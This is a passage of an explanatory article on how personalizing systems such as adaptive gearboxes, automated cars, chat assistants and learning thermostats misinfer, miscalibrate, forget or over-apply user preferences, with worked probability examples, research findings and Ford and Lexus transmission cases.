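# Safety risks when personalizing systems misinfer or lose a user's preferences

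## How systems infer preferences and how the inference fails

Personalization adjusts a product's behaviour to the person who uses it. Some products let the user make the adjustments through a settings menu. Others estimate what the user wants from what they do or say, a process called preference inference, and act on the estimate without waiting for an instruction. For example, an automatic gearbox holds a lower gear for a driver who accelerates hard, a thermostat starts the heating before its owner gets up, and a chat assistant carries a dietary preference from one conversation into the next.

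A system's user model is the information it holds about one user and uses to decide how to behave toward that user. It may be a handful of numbers, a paragraph of text, or a pattern of activations (the values a neural network computes as it processes an input). Some of the evidence for it comes from implicit signals, which are behaviours that the system treats as signs of a preference, such as watching a video to the end or braking late. Explicit signals are deliberate statements, such as pressing "not interested". Implicit signals attract designers because they are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but they are only loosely tied to what the user wants. Some drivers would like an automated car to drive differently from the way they do, and time spent on a feed is a poor measure of whether the viewer wanted to spend it.

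### Updating an estimate

The textbook way to learn from such signals is Bayesian. The system starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each preference the user might have. For each possible preference, it also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a user with that preference would behave as this user just did. The system multiplies each preference's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

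A car that adapts its responses to its driver might start with a probability of 0.7 that the driver wants cautious responses and 0.3 that the driver wants sporty ones. It then records three hard accelerations. A sporty driver accelerates hard with probability 0.6 at each opportunity and a cautious driver with probability 0.2, so each hard acceleration is three times as likely from a sporty driver. Three independent observations multiply the odds of "sporty" by 27, from 3:7 to 81:7, which raises its probability to 0.92.

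But suppose all three accelerations came from a single motorway merge, in which the driver had to press, lift off and press again to fit into a gap. A cautious driver who produced one of them would very probably have produced the others. Counted as one observation, they move the odds only to 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56. The software that reports 0.92 is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Over a hundred drivers with this record, it would report 92% confidence for each and be right about 56 of them.

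The cold start is the period in which a system has little or no evidence about a user and must act on a default. The default need not be the same for everyone. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which is about how fast stored facts should expire, describes a hierarchy in which an entry with no history uses its group's parameters until its own observations gradually take over. Defaults can also be accidental. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that language models without specific training often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. When a traveller does want the cheapest option, this assumption looks the same as a good inference.

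*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which simulated travellers chose among three flights in each of five rounds. An assistant tried to predict each choice and was then told the right answer. A program that computed exact Bayesian updates over all 624 possible sets of preferences picked correctly on fresh flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models barely improved after the first round, and the best of them finished at 58%. Training three small models to imitate the exact program's guesses, including its early mistakes, raised their accuracy to between 68% and 76%. All these models are several generations old, so their scores are no guide to current ones, but the results do show that a model can be given all the evidence and make almost no use of it.

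### Deciding what to do with the estimate

To decide how to act, a system needs to weigh how bad each error would be as well as how probable it is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, where each possible loss is weighted by its probability. Suppose that a sporty response to a cautious driver has a loss of 10, a cautious response to a sporty driver has a loss of 1, and a correct response has a loss of 0. If *p* is the probability that the driver prefers sporty responses, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) for acting sporty and *p* for acting cautious. The two are equal at *p* = 10/11, about 0.91, so the car should act sporty only when *p* is higher than that.

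So the double counting changes the decision. At 0.92, sporty responses are slightly better (an expected loss of 0.80 against 0.92). At the correct figure of 0.56, they are much worse (4.4 against 0.56). If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, both figures would exceed it, and the double counting would do no harm. Overconfidence is most dangerous when one error is much worse than the other, because the threshold is then close to certainty and it matters whether a confidence of 90% is justified.

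Language models are weak at estimating how likely they are to be right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of prompting an agent to report its own confidence, and all three produced scores consistently higher than the agent's success rate. A designer could still use the scores to tell a safer guess from a riskier one, but would need to correct them against observed results before comparing them with a threshold of 0.91.

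Besides acting or holding back, a system can ask the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on to Outlook that estimated from the text of an open message how likely the reader was to want a calendar appointment. If the likelihood was below one threshold, LookOut did nothing. If it was above a higher threshold, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the details. In between, it asked the reader.

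The car can use the same scheme. If asking the driver causes half a unit of annoyance and the driver answers truthfully, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95. Both 0.56 and 0.92 are in that range, so the miscalibrated car and the well-calibrated one would both ask, and the driver would correct both.

Horvitz argued that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is deep in another task, so the system's threshold for acting should be higher then. He also recommended "doing less" when the evidence is thin. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened a view of the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

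### How fast to forget

The arithmetic so far assumes that the driver's preference doesn't change. Drift is change over time in what a user wants, and a system that gives a five-year-old observation the same weight as yesterday's will adapt to drift very slowly. The simplest remedy is an exponential average. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines the new estimate as the old one plus a fraction α of the latest error. An observation *j* steps old then carries the weight α(1 − α)^*j*, as MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* shows by expanding the formula, so the weight of old evidence shrinks geometrically but never reaches zero.

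When α is 0.1, what the system has already learned keeps 0.9 of its influence after one new observation, 0.81 after two, and less than 0.1 after 22. When α is 0.5, it keeps less than 0.1 after four.

Suppose the car scores each trip from 0 (cautious) to 1 (sporty), and a cautious owner lends it to a friend who scores 1 on four trips. If each new trip has a weight of α = 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.94, and the owner gets back a car set up for the friend. At α = 0.1, it rises only to 0.34. But if the owner's own taste has changed permanently, the estimate at α = 0.1 will be stale for weeks, meaning that it was once right but no longer is.

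Fast forgetting also causes trouble without a visitor, because even a lone driver with a fixed taste varies from trip to trip. If that variation is random, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single trip, which comes to 23% at α = 0.1 and 58% at α = 0.5. The estimate therefore varies two and a half times as much at the higher α, even when the driver's taste hasn't changed. Lowering α reduces this variation but makes the car slower to adapt when the taste does change, so no value of α removes both problems.

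A single rate of forgetting is too crude because facts about one person stay true for different lengths of time. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, give the example of a user who mentions eating a bagel for breakfast and working as a teacher. The system should forget the bagel by the next day and remember the job for years, but a single rate either drops the job too early or keeps the bagel too long. Considering a fact's content helps only partly, because a routine for one person is a passing phase for another. In their 909 generated user histories, content alone explained at most 36% of the variation in how stable facts were. They also tested standard methods for teaching a network new facts without erasing old ones. The best of these recalled valid facts 82% of the time but never answered "unknown" after a fact had expired.

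Designers who do set separate decay rates for different kinds of information can choose surprising ones. The memory system in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives facts about a user's identity a half-life of 19 days, but gives preferences and habits a half-life of six days, so about 3% of a preference's strength remains after a month. That seems more than enough for a breakfast order, but it would be alarming for a standing request not to mention a dead relative, which could plausibly also count as a preference.

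Alternatively, a system can forget only where its predictions have started to fail. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, study systems that pick one response and learn only from the user's rating of it. They prove that no fixed rate of experimenting with alternatives works well both for users whose preferences stay the same and for users whose preferences change. When an error is larger than usual for a user, their method restores uncertainty only about the features involved. For example, a user who now wants longer answers does not have to teach the system again that facts matter.

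The researchers tested the method on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, with artificial changes of preference added. At a moderate level of change, it beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. Models that stopped learning at deployment scored 0.480, compared with 0.537 for random selection, so an outdated user model can be worse than none. Predictions about helpfulness, factuality and fluency were least accurate for the users who cared most about those qualities.

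### The same behaviour fits many preferences

The car example assumed its likelihoods, 0.6 and 0.2. Those numbers depend on a theory of how people with a certain preference behave, including the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot learn this theory from observing behavior alone.

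A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour, and some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour. For example, a driver who accelerates hard may love speed and be good at getting it, want nothing and act from fixed habit, or hate speed and always choose the worst available action. All three accounts predict the same accelerations, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

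A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two accounts, silly as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By that measure, the silly accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because each consists of the observed behaviour plus a line or two. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost no length, so a sensible account and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue and conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the silly ones. Even without that claim, the result about opposites is a serious problem, because a system that settled on the wrong one would work against its user.

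Economists who study choice over time face the same difficulty. They try to infer people's rewards, their beliefs about the consequences of their actions, and their patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behaviour alone does not determine a unique answer. The problem is easier when one of the three is already known. For example, a professional tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so researchers could assume that goal and infer what servers believe about their own serves.

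*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the result for biased perception. It models a user who tries options, sees how they turn out and gradually favours the better ones. If this user registers only half of the good outcomes, a restaurant that is good 80% of the time seems good 40% of the time. The user's choices then match those of a user who sees every outcome correctly and whose restaurant really is good 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart.

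An observer can sometimes detect bias by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite, sticks with it. The observer learns nothing from this test if the distortion is fixed, like the restaurant-goer's. Running the test would also require a product to give its users bad results on purpose.

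The theorem rules out inferring preferences without any assumptions, but nobody builds a thermostat or any other personalizing system that way. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few minimal assumptions about what people want and how they plan, systems can learn the rest from data. They point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, which would be possible only if they shared such assumptions.

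In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried assuming that people plan the same way across similar tasks, and also that either people are close to optimal or their goals are known in some of the tasks. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

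The results, from simulated agents moving around small grids, were mixed. Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to learn this introduced errors larger than the gain. A later paper on training language models from human ratings, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), cites a slightly more encouraging finding that explicitly modeling structured human irrationality can help infer what people want.

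The other way to narrow the choice is to ask well-chosen questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) describes a program that questions a simulated film-goer by offering up to ten pairs of films. The film-goer has hidden tastes over eight attributes. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of those tastes and picks the pair whose answer should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On average, its final recommendation ranked in the top tenth of the unseen films. An ordinary small language model did no better than chance (a normalized rank of 0.50, where 0 is best). After training on the program's dialogues, it reached 0.10, though the skill did not carry over to a type of task it had not trained on.

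Real people's answers are less reliable than those of simulated film-goers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. A person's answer is usually much better evidence of their preferences than a hard acceleration, but it can still be wrong.

### Five failures, and when they are dangerous

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Example |
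|---|---|---|
| Misinference | The estimate of what the user wants is wrong | A car treats a forced merge as a taste for speed |
| Poor calibration | The system's confidence does not match how often it is right | The car's software reports 0.92 on evidence worth 0.56 |
| Staleness | An estimate that was right no longer is | An assistant suggests steakhouses to a user who has since become vegetarian |
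| Loss | A correct estimate or setting disappears | An update puts a driver's gentle-braking setting back to the factory value |
| Over-application | A true fact about the user affects something it has no bearing on | An assistant fills a nurse's tax question with hospital comparisons |

These failures can occur together, but they need different repairs. More evidence helps with misinference but not with over-application, where the fact is already correct. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a request for a cat's present in which unrelated user preferences, containing words such as "reunion" and "lively", pushed the answer toward a party. Better storage prevents loss but can make staleness worse. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models and found that 52% of responses mainly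 acted on a remembered preference even after the user had revised it. A reset returns a user model or setting to its default. It is welcome when the user chooses it, for instance before selling a car, but an accidental reset is a loss that puts the user back at the cold start, possibly without their knowing.

None of the five is a safety problem in itself; a bad film recommendation, for example, only wastes a minute. Whether a wrong guess is dangerous depends first on what the system controls. The same mistaken value of 0.92 is harmless if it sets the colour of the dashboard lights but dangerous if it sets how hard the car pulls into a gap. Software that only produces words can also be dangerous, because people act on its advice. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes memory in chat assistants as a safety-critical component as much as a feature.

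How quickly the user notices an error also matters. A driver feels unwanted acceleration within a second, but someone whose assistant tailors medical advice to an outdated fact without saying so sees only one fluent answer. With no untailored version to compare it with, they may never object, so the system receives no correction and keeps using the outdated fact.

The remaining question is whether the act can be undone. LookOut let users edit its appointments before saving them, and they could dismiss it by saying "go away." A sent email or a collision can't be undone. Even when an act can be undone, the system must also correct the inference that caused it. A driver can brake to cancel a sporty surge, but if the software keeps its estimate at 0.92, the car will surge again at the next merge.

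## Gearboxes and automated cars that learn from their drivers

An automatic gearbox has to decide when to change gear and then make the change. In most modern cars, software in a computer called the transmission control module does both, and it adjusts how it does each as the car is driven. Manufacturers and mechanics call both adjustments "adaptive", which has caused much confusion.

Clutch adaptation adjusts how the gearbox carries out a shift, to compensate for variation and wear in its parts, while style adaptation adjusts when it shifts, to suit the driver. Only style adaptation infers preferences. A gearbox with clutch adaptation alone has a model of its own hardware but no user model, even if it is marketed as learning.

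### Learning the clutches

To change gear, an automatic gearbox releases one clutch while it applies another. Fluid pressure pushes the plates of each clutch together, and electrically operated valves set the pressure. If the incoming clutch grips too hard, the passengers feel a jolt. If it grips too late, neither clutch holds the engine and the engine speed briefly jumps, which mechanics call a flare.

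The right pressure differs between two gearboxes of the same design, because their parts are never quite identical, and it changes as the clutches wear. General Motors' *Information on Transmission Adaptive Functions* (2014), a bulletin for repair technicians, explains how one eight-speed gearbox corrects for this. Sensors measure the speeds of the gearbox's input and output shafts. During a shift, the ratio between the two speeds moves from the old gear's value to the new one, so the control module can calculate how long the shift took. It compares this with the timing that GM's engineers chose, which is the same for every driver. The module softens the next shift if the last one was too fast, and therefore harsh, and firms it up if the last one was too slow.

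Gears Magazine's *Shifty Business* (2024), an article for repair shops, describes how GM software stores the corrections. A table holds a number between −30 and +30 for each level of engine load. Positive numbers add pressure and negative numbers remove it. A reset returns every cell to zero. Each time the gearbox shifts under a given load, the module applies that cell's number, measures how long the shift takes and adjusts the number. The limits keep a run of odd readings from pushing the pressure to an extreme, but a badly worn clutch can need more correction than they allow.

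The driver still influences the table indirectly, because a cell changes only when a shift happens under its load. Someone who always accelerates gently will leave the heavy-load cells near zero and may then get a rough shift on the first hard overtake. Although the table does not estimate what the driver wants, it does reflect the driver's habits, which may be one reason people confuse the two kinds of adaptation.

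### Learning the driver

Style adaptation adjusts the shift table, in which engineers program the gear for each combination of speed, throttle position and engine load. A table tuned for economy changes up early, which keeps engine speed low and saves fuel, while a sporty table holds each gear longer. The software treats the driver's use of the pedals as an implicit signal of preference and makes the shifts earlier or later to match.

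Suppose that, at moderate throttle, the economy table sets the shift from second gear to third at 30 km/h and the sporty table sets it at 50 km/h. The software keeps the running score described in the previous section, from 0 (cautious) to 1 (sporty), and shifts at 30 + 20 × score km/h. A driver with a score of 0.1 gets third gear at 32 km/h, and a driver with a score of 0.9 gets it at 48 km/h. Real systems are more elaborate, but in this example the score is the entire user model.

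Mitsubishi put an early system of this kind, called INVECS, in the 1992 Galant. Sensors tracked six quantities, and fuzzy logic (rules that work with degrees, such as "fairly hard braking", instead of sharp cut-offs) changed the shift pattern during the drive to match the driver's style. It also shifted down on descents so that the engine helped slow the car. A second version, introduced in the FTO in 1994, adjusted to the driver's habits over time and also let the driver choose gears by hand. A mistaken adjustment to the driver's habits lasts beyond the trip, whereas a downshift for a hill ends when the road levels out.

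Manufacturers have been vague about how well this works. The motoring website The Truth About Cars (2007) reported that Subaru could not give a mileage at which its gearbox would match its driver. Mercedes said its control unit might need a couple of thousand miles to adapt to a driver's throttle and braking. None of the manufacturers the writer contacted could supply test results comparing a gearbox with and without the learning, though the first patents were then 20 years old. The article is too old to be a guide to current gearboxes, but it shows that companies sold the feature for years without publishing evidence that it helped.

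A reader who commented on the article described a problem that more driving data would not fix. He drove to work absent-mindedly, not caring what the gearbox did, and drove home aggressively to work off the day's frustrations. A gearbox that learned his average style would be too aggressive for the drive to work and not aggressive enough for the drive home, every weekday.

### Two drivers, one gearbox

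Sharing a car makes the same problem worse. Mercedes told The Truth About Cars that its gearbox would average the driving styles of people who shared a car. In the example above, if two drivers with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 make equal numbers of trips and the software learns slowly, the score settles near 0.5 and the gearbox shifts into third at 40 km/h. That is 8 km/h too late for one driver and too early for the other. If the software learns quickly, each driver who takes over from the other starts with a car set up for the previous driver.

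Gears Magazine describes a household in which one driver accelerates hard from every stop sign and the other cruises on the highway. The car rarely changes gear on the highway, so the gearbox learns mostly from shifts under heavy throttle. The highway driver then gets uncomfortably hard shifts until the software readjusts, after which the other driver complains that the shifts are lazy. The magazine attributes this to the table that corrects clutch pressure. That explanation doesn't fit GM's account, in which the module is designed to produce the same shift timing for everyone, but it would fit a gearbox that adapts to driving style.

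The magazine says such a car is working as designed and advises mechanics to "educate the customer." It adds that the only way to diagnose the problem is to ride with the customer and ask who else drives the car, a question the software has no way to ask.

Another reader of the 2007 article proposed that the gearbox identify the driver from the key, as some luxury cars already did to set the seats and mirrors. He also suggested treating a manual gear change as a correction for the software to learn from. Identifying the key would distinguish two people who carry their own keys, but it wouldn't help when the same man drives in different moods. Learning from manual changes, which are explicit signals, might help in that case.

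### What happens after a reset

A car's computer sometimes must be reset when its gearbox is replaced. Gears Magazine describes a gearbox that fails after 180,000 miles, having slipped for months. The mechanic fits a remanufactured one, and on the test drive it slams into every gear. The computer is still applying the corrections it learned for the worn-out gearbox, though the mechanic suspects a bad rebuild. Hyundai's *Automatic Transaxle Control Module* (2016) instructs technicians to erase the learned values after replacing the gearbox or its control module, and warns of flares or harsh shifts if they don't.

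General Motors' *Information on Transmission Adaptive Functions and Correcting Low Mileage Harsh Shifts* (2025) notes that a software update clears the learned clutch values. The gearbox then has to relearn them, so an owner who comes in for an update could leave with rougher shifts than before. On many models, the technician can run a "fast learn" routine with the vehicle standing still, followed by a test drive. If the shift from sixth gear to seventh is still poor, the technician holds sixth for about five miles at low engine speed, then makes 15 gentle shifts into seventh at roughly 15% throttle. These steps work only if the gearbox fluid is between 35°C and 95°C.

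Even a technician cannot reliably tell what the gearbox has learned. The diagnostic tool displays "No" or "Yes" for each clutch, and GM warns that a "Yes" can mislead. It means only that the conditions for learning have occurred at least twice, so the shift may still be bad. A busy technician could easily mistake the presence of some evidence for confidence that the estimate is right.

Relearning can also hide a fault. GM cautions that the procedure may improve a high-mileage vehicle's shifts for a while, but that the vehicle will most likely come back with the same symptoms.

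Owners can't see these values and usually can't erase them at home. According to Gears Magazine, disconnecting the battery for 20 minutes was enough on earlier systems, but newer ones may require a scan tool. *Ford trans relearn*, a workshop procedure from Vehicle Service Pros, warns that unhooking the battery will not clear the transmission control module's memory. In 2007, Mercedes dealers would reset the learned style for free if an owner disliked it, and they also reset it on used cars before resale. However, owners could request a reset only if they knew that their gearbox had been learning from them.

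### What Ford told its technicians and what owners allege they heard

Ford's *10R80 Automatic Transmission* (2018), bulletin TSB 18-2079, deals with harsh or delayed shifts in some 2017 F-150 pickup trucks with the 10R80, a ten-speed automatic gearbox. Ford instructed technicians to reprogram the powertrain computer and warn the customer that the computer learns "the transmission's unique parameters", that a reset makes it start learning again, and that shifts might be firmer than normal for several days.

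This describes clutch adaptation, but some owners allege that they were told something else. In *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2020), a filing in the Illinois suit *O'Connor v. Ford Motor Company*, Daniel Fair alleges that his $78,000 F-150 slipped, jerked and slammed into gear within its first thousand miles. He took it to a dealer after about 5,000 miles, and alleges that employees told him the gearbox needed to learn his driving habits and the problem would then correct itself. When he returned with the same complaint at about 10,000 miles, he alleges, employees told him they were waiting for a software update.

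Another plaintiff, Michael Barcelona, alleges that a mechanic promised him the trouble would stop once the truck had covered 5,000 miles. He returned with the truck at 8,348 miles. GM also treats harsh shifts in its own gearboxes below about 5,000 miles as something that learning may cure, so the mechanic's figure is not absurd, but Ford had given a period of days in its notice.

An owner who thinks the software is learning their driving style will wait for more driving to fix the mismatch behind the rough shifts. But if the software is learning the clutches, shifts that are still rough after a week or two suggest a faulty part or faulty software, and the owner should take the car back while the warranty lasts. Ford's bulletins do not rule out that the 10R80 also adapts to its driver, but the firm shifts in the warning come from the software relearning the gearbox.

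In later instructions, Ford also treats persistent trouble as a fault in the truck. Under Ford (2020), another bulletin with the same customer notice, technicians must replace the main control valve body (the block of valves that directs the fluid) if the problem persists after a relearning drive. In a later bulletin covering vehicles up to the 2023 model year, Ford suggested that the learning software itself may be unable to keep up with changes as the hardware breaks in.

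No court has found the 10R80 defective. The Illinois plaintiffs allege that a flaw in design or manufacture makes 2017–2020 F-150s jerk, lunge and hesitate, with a risk of serious injury. The judge let parts of the case continue in March 2025 and January 2026, according to *O'Connor v. Ford Motor Company*, a case page from the legal news service Law360. The January ruling concerned a Massachusetts driver's claim under state consumer law. Ford had argued that this claim merely derived from the driver's fraud claims, but the judge found that it could stand independently, even though he had already dismissed the fraud claim (Top Class Actions, 2026). In February, the judge excluded some of the expert testimony and admitted the rest, according to Mealey's *Experts Opining On Data To Consider Class Certification Partially Admitted* (2026).

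In September 2026 the judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. Law360's *F-150 Drivers Denied Class Cert. In Ford Transmission Suit* reports that the judge refused because a class action waiver blocked the warranty claims and the owners had not shown a defect common to all the trucks. The refusal does not decide whether any particular truck is faulty. In a separate Massachusetts suit over the same gearbox, *McCabe v. Ford Motor Company*, another judge dismissed all but three of the claims.

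New class actions in Australia also allege a design defect. *Ford hits legal pothole over alleged reliability defects* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October on one alleging defective transmissions and sudden loss of power. *Ford targeted in class action alleging defective transmissions* (Neilson, 2026) reported in December on another, which covers about 20,000 vehicles with the 10R80, including Ranger and Everest models. The law firm behind it alleges harsh or delayed shifts, hesitation and loss of power.

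### The Lexus ES, and whether a learned style has caused a crash

Owners of 2002–2006 Lexus ES 300 and ES 330 sedans similarly complained that their cars hesitated and lurched. *LA Times Reports on 4th Generation ES Transmission Issues, Lexus Responds* (Kevin, 2010), a post on the fan site Lexus Enthusiast, quotes the newspaper's allegations and reprints the company's reply. The *Los Angeles Times* reported from internal documents that Toyota, which owns Lexus, had repeatedly changed the cars' software to try to stop the lurching. In August 2002, a Toyota quality manager wrote that the repair should go only to "critical customer complaints." According to the newspaper, other owners had to wait until late 2003, when Toyota advised more than 100,000 of them to bring in their cars for a "product enhancement."

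Lexus replied that the hesitation and momentary surge affected drivability and customer satisfaction but had no bearing on safety or unintended acceleration. It defined a surge as a very slight slowing and speeding up, typically of two miles per hour or less, while the driver holds the throttle steady. It also said that 98% of customers were satisfied with their car's performance, and that shifting is often a matter of preference, since some people like quick, firm shifts and others like slow, gentle ones.

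The appeal to preference is reasonable for firmness but less convincing for hesitation, since hardly anyone prefers a car that responds late. A short delay is an irritation on an empty road, but during a turn across oncoming traffic it could put the car in another vehicle's path. Satisfaction figures do not measure that risk. Lexus, however, did not attribute the hesitation to a learned driving style when it replied, and the complaints are not evidence of one.

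No official investigation on the public record has tied a crash to a gearbox that learned a driver's style wrongly. The nearest case is an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, into 2002–2003 Toyota Camrys, Solaras and Lexus ES 300s, summarised in its *ODI Resume* (2004). NHTSA examined whether the electronic throttle could make the engine speed up, or fail to slow down, when the driver's foot was off the accelerator. That would be a failure to obey the driver and would not involve inferring the driver's preferences.

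Investigators interviewed people about 149 reports. They identified 20 vehicles that had reportedly surged several times, with two minor crashes and no injuries. They had too little information to determine the cause of another 28 incidents that owners had reported to the agency. These included 21 crashes, one of them a fatal fall from the fourth floor of a parking garage. The agency found no defect trend and closed the inquiry, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect.

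NHTSA's method also made it unlikely to detect a learning error. Of about 260 complaints that contained words such as "surge" or "crash", it set aside 84 because they concerned other matters, such as the transmission, engine control or brakes. A complaint about a wrongly learned shift pattern would have belonged in that group. Such an error would also be hard to prove afterwards if the software had kept adjusting since the incident.

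The absence of a documented crash is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Such crashes are probably rare, though, because the software chooses among gears that its designers already consider safe, and a driver can override a poor choice with the accelerator, the brake or a manual gear selection. An automated car that learned how closely to follow or how late to brake could do far more harm.

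### Copying the driver's style

Much research on automated driving has assumed that a car should learn by demonstration. The car records how its owner drives, estimates the trade-offs behind that driving, and makes the same trade-offs itself. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car that drives as they do.

The researchers recruited 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24 and the rest 30 or 31. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers while an automated car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own from the first session, and another student's. None of the students knew that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed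 the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out wobbles caused by the oversensitive steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by such quirks.

To compare styles, the researchers gave each a defensiveness score. They measured features such as the distance to the car ahead, the point where braking began and the speed in a turn, and reversed the sign of the speeds so that a higher number always meant more defensive driving. They normalized each feature across the participants, averaged the features within each task, and then averaged the four task scores. The right-turn task, for example, used speed at the intersection and maximum speed in the turn. If the normalization is in standard deviations, a student who was half a standard deviation slower than average on the first and one standard deviation slower on the second would score 0.75 for that task. On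 the overall score, 13 of the 15 students fell between the aggressive and defensive cars.

After each ride, the students rated how much they would like to use that style every day and how similar it was to their own. On average, they preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Yet in each task, 80% to 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they believed was theirs (0.86), but the defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs correlated much less with that of their actual style (0.40). Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving.

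Both of the obvious ways to personalize the car can therefore fail. A car that copies its owner's driving will tend to be more aggressive than the owner wants, which is more dangerous than being too cautious. Asking owners how the car should drive can also mislead, because they may sincerely answer "like me" and still want a less aggressive style than their own. Basu and colleagues connect their result with an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

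The preference for caution was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached quickly, and stopping at a light before a left turn. When a car ahead slowed on the expressway, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had left more room there than the "defensive" car did, and one complained of leaving too much. Making every copied style a little gentler would have been the wrong correction in that task.

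The sample is small, and the statistics make it look larger. The main test has 60 degrees of freedom because it uses every student's choices in all four tasks and counts each tied favourite separately. A cautious student is likely to make cautious choices throughout, so the test treats related choices as independent evidence. Only nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one task. The other six apparently never did, so copying their driving would have suited them.

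It is also uncertain whether the students chose a ride because they thought it was theirs. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so some may have enjoyed a ride first and then claimed it as their own. The simulator did not move, so students could see a hard stop but not feel it. They had only four styles to choose from, so the one they liked best may not have been the one they wanted.

A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the point about self-knowledge. It examines how people want an automated car to position itself from side to side. Participants had difficulty telling styles apart and misclassified their own. They gave their own style mediocre ratings, generally well below the ratings they gave two others, which the researchers call "passive" and "rail".

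The same study cites many earlier studies that found a strong correlation between how people drive and how they like to be driven. This correlation and Basu and colleagues' findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If everyone wanted a car exactly one point more defensive than their own driving, the correlation would be perfect, but a car that copied its owner would be wrong for every person. A driver's behaviour would still be good evidence of what the driver wants, provided that the software knew the size of the gap. For the students, the gap changed with the task and once changed direction, so the software would have to learn it separately for different situations.

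The gap may also change over time. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* raises the possibility that people will accept more aggressive automated driving as they come to trust it. If so, a preference that a car measured in its first month could be out of date by its second year.

### Modes that the driver selects

Cars from 2025 and 2026 often let drivers choose a setting instead of inferring what they prefer. General Motors' 2025 bulletin describes a truck that combines both approaches. Its clutches adapt automatically, but the driver can move the lever to a manual position and hold a particular gear. For automated driving, Tesla's supervised software in 2025 let the driver pick a profile, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", so the car did not have to infer a preference for speed from events such as a forced merge.

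A menu of driving modes removes several of the difficulties in this section. Two people who share a car can each choose a mode. The car displays the current setting, so drivers can spot an unwanted reset more easily, and they can reverse a bad choice with a single action. Learned shift points have none of these advantages. This is a good argument for restricting automatic learning to the hardware, where the target is measurable and doesn't depend on drivers' tastes.

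Modes have weaknesses too. One setting applies to the whole trip, although the students in the 2018 study wanted different degrees of caution in different situations. People may also choose a mode by self-image. A driver who thinks of himself as normal may pick "standard" without knowing how closely it follows the car ahead. The students were poor at recognising their own driving, but they could all rate a ride they had just taken. A short trial of each mode would probably reveal more about an owner's preference than a label or a month of watching the owner drive.

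## The learning thermostat

A thermostat's mistakes can be harder to notice than a bad gear change, because a thermostat does much of its work while the household is asleep or out. An ordinary programmable thermostat follows a schedule that its owner enters. The schedule saves energy if it includes setbacks, periods of reduced heating or cooling when people are away or in bed, but many owners find the programming so awkward that they never do it. Nest Labs designed its Learning Thermostat to create the schedule for them. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when a standard programmable model cost $30 to $40, and was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning.

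### Writing a schedule from turns of the dial

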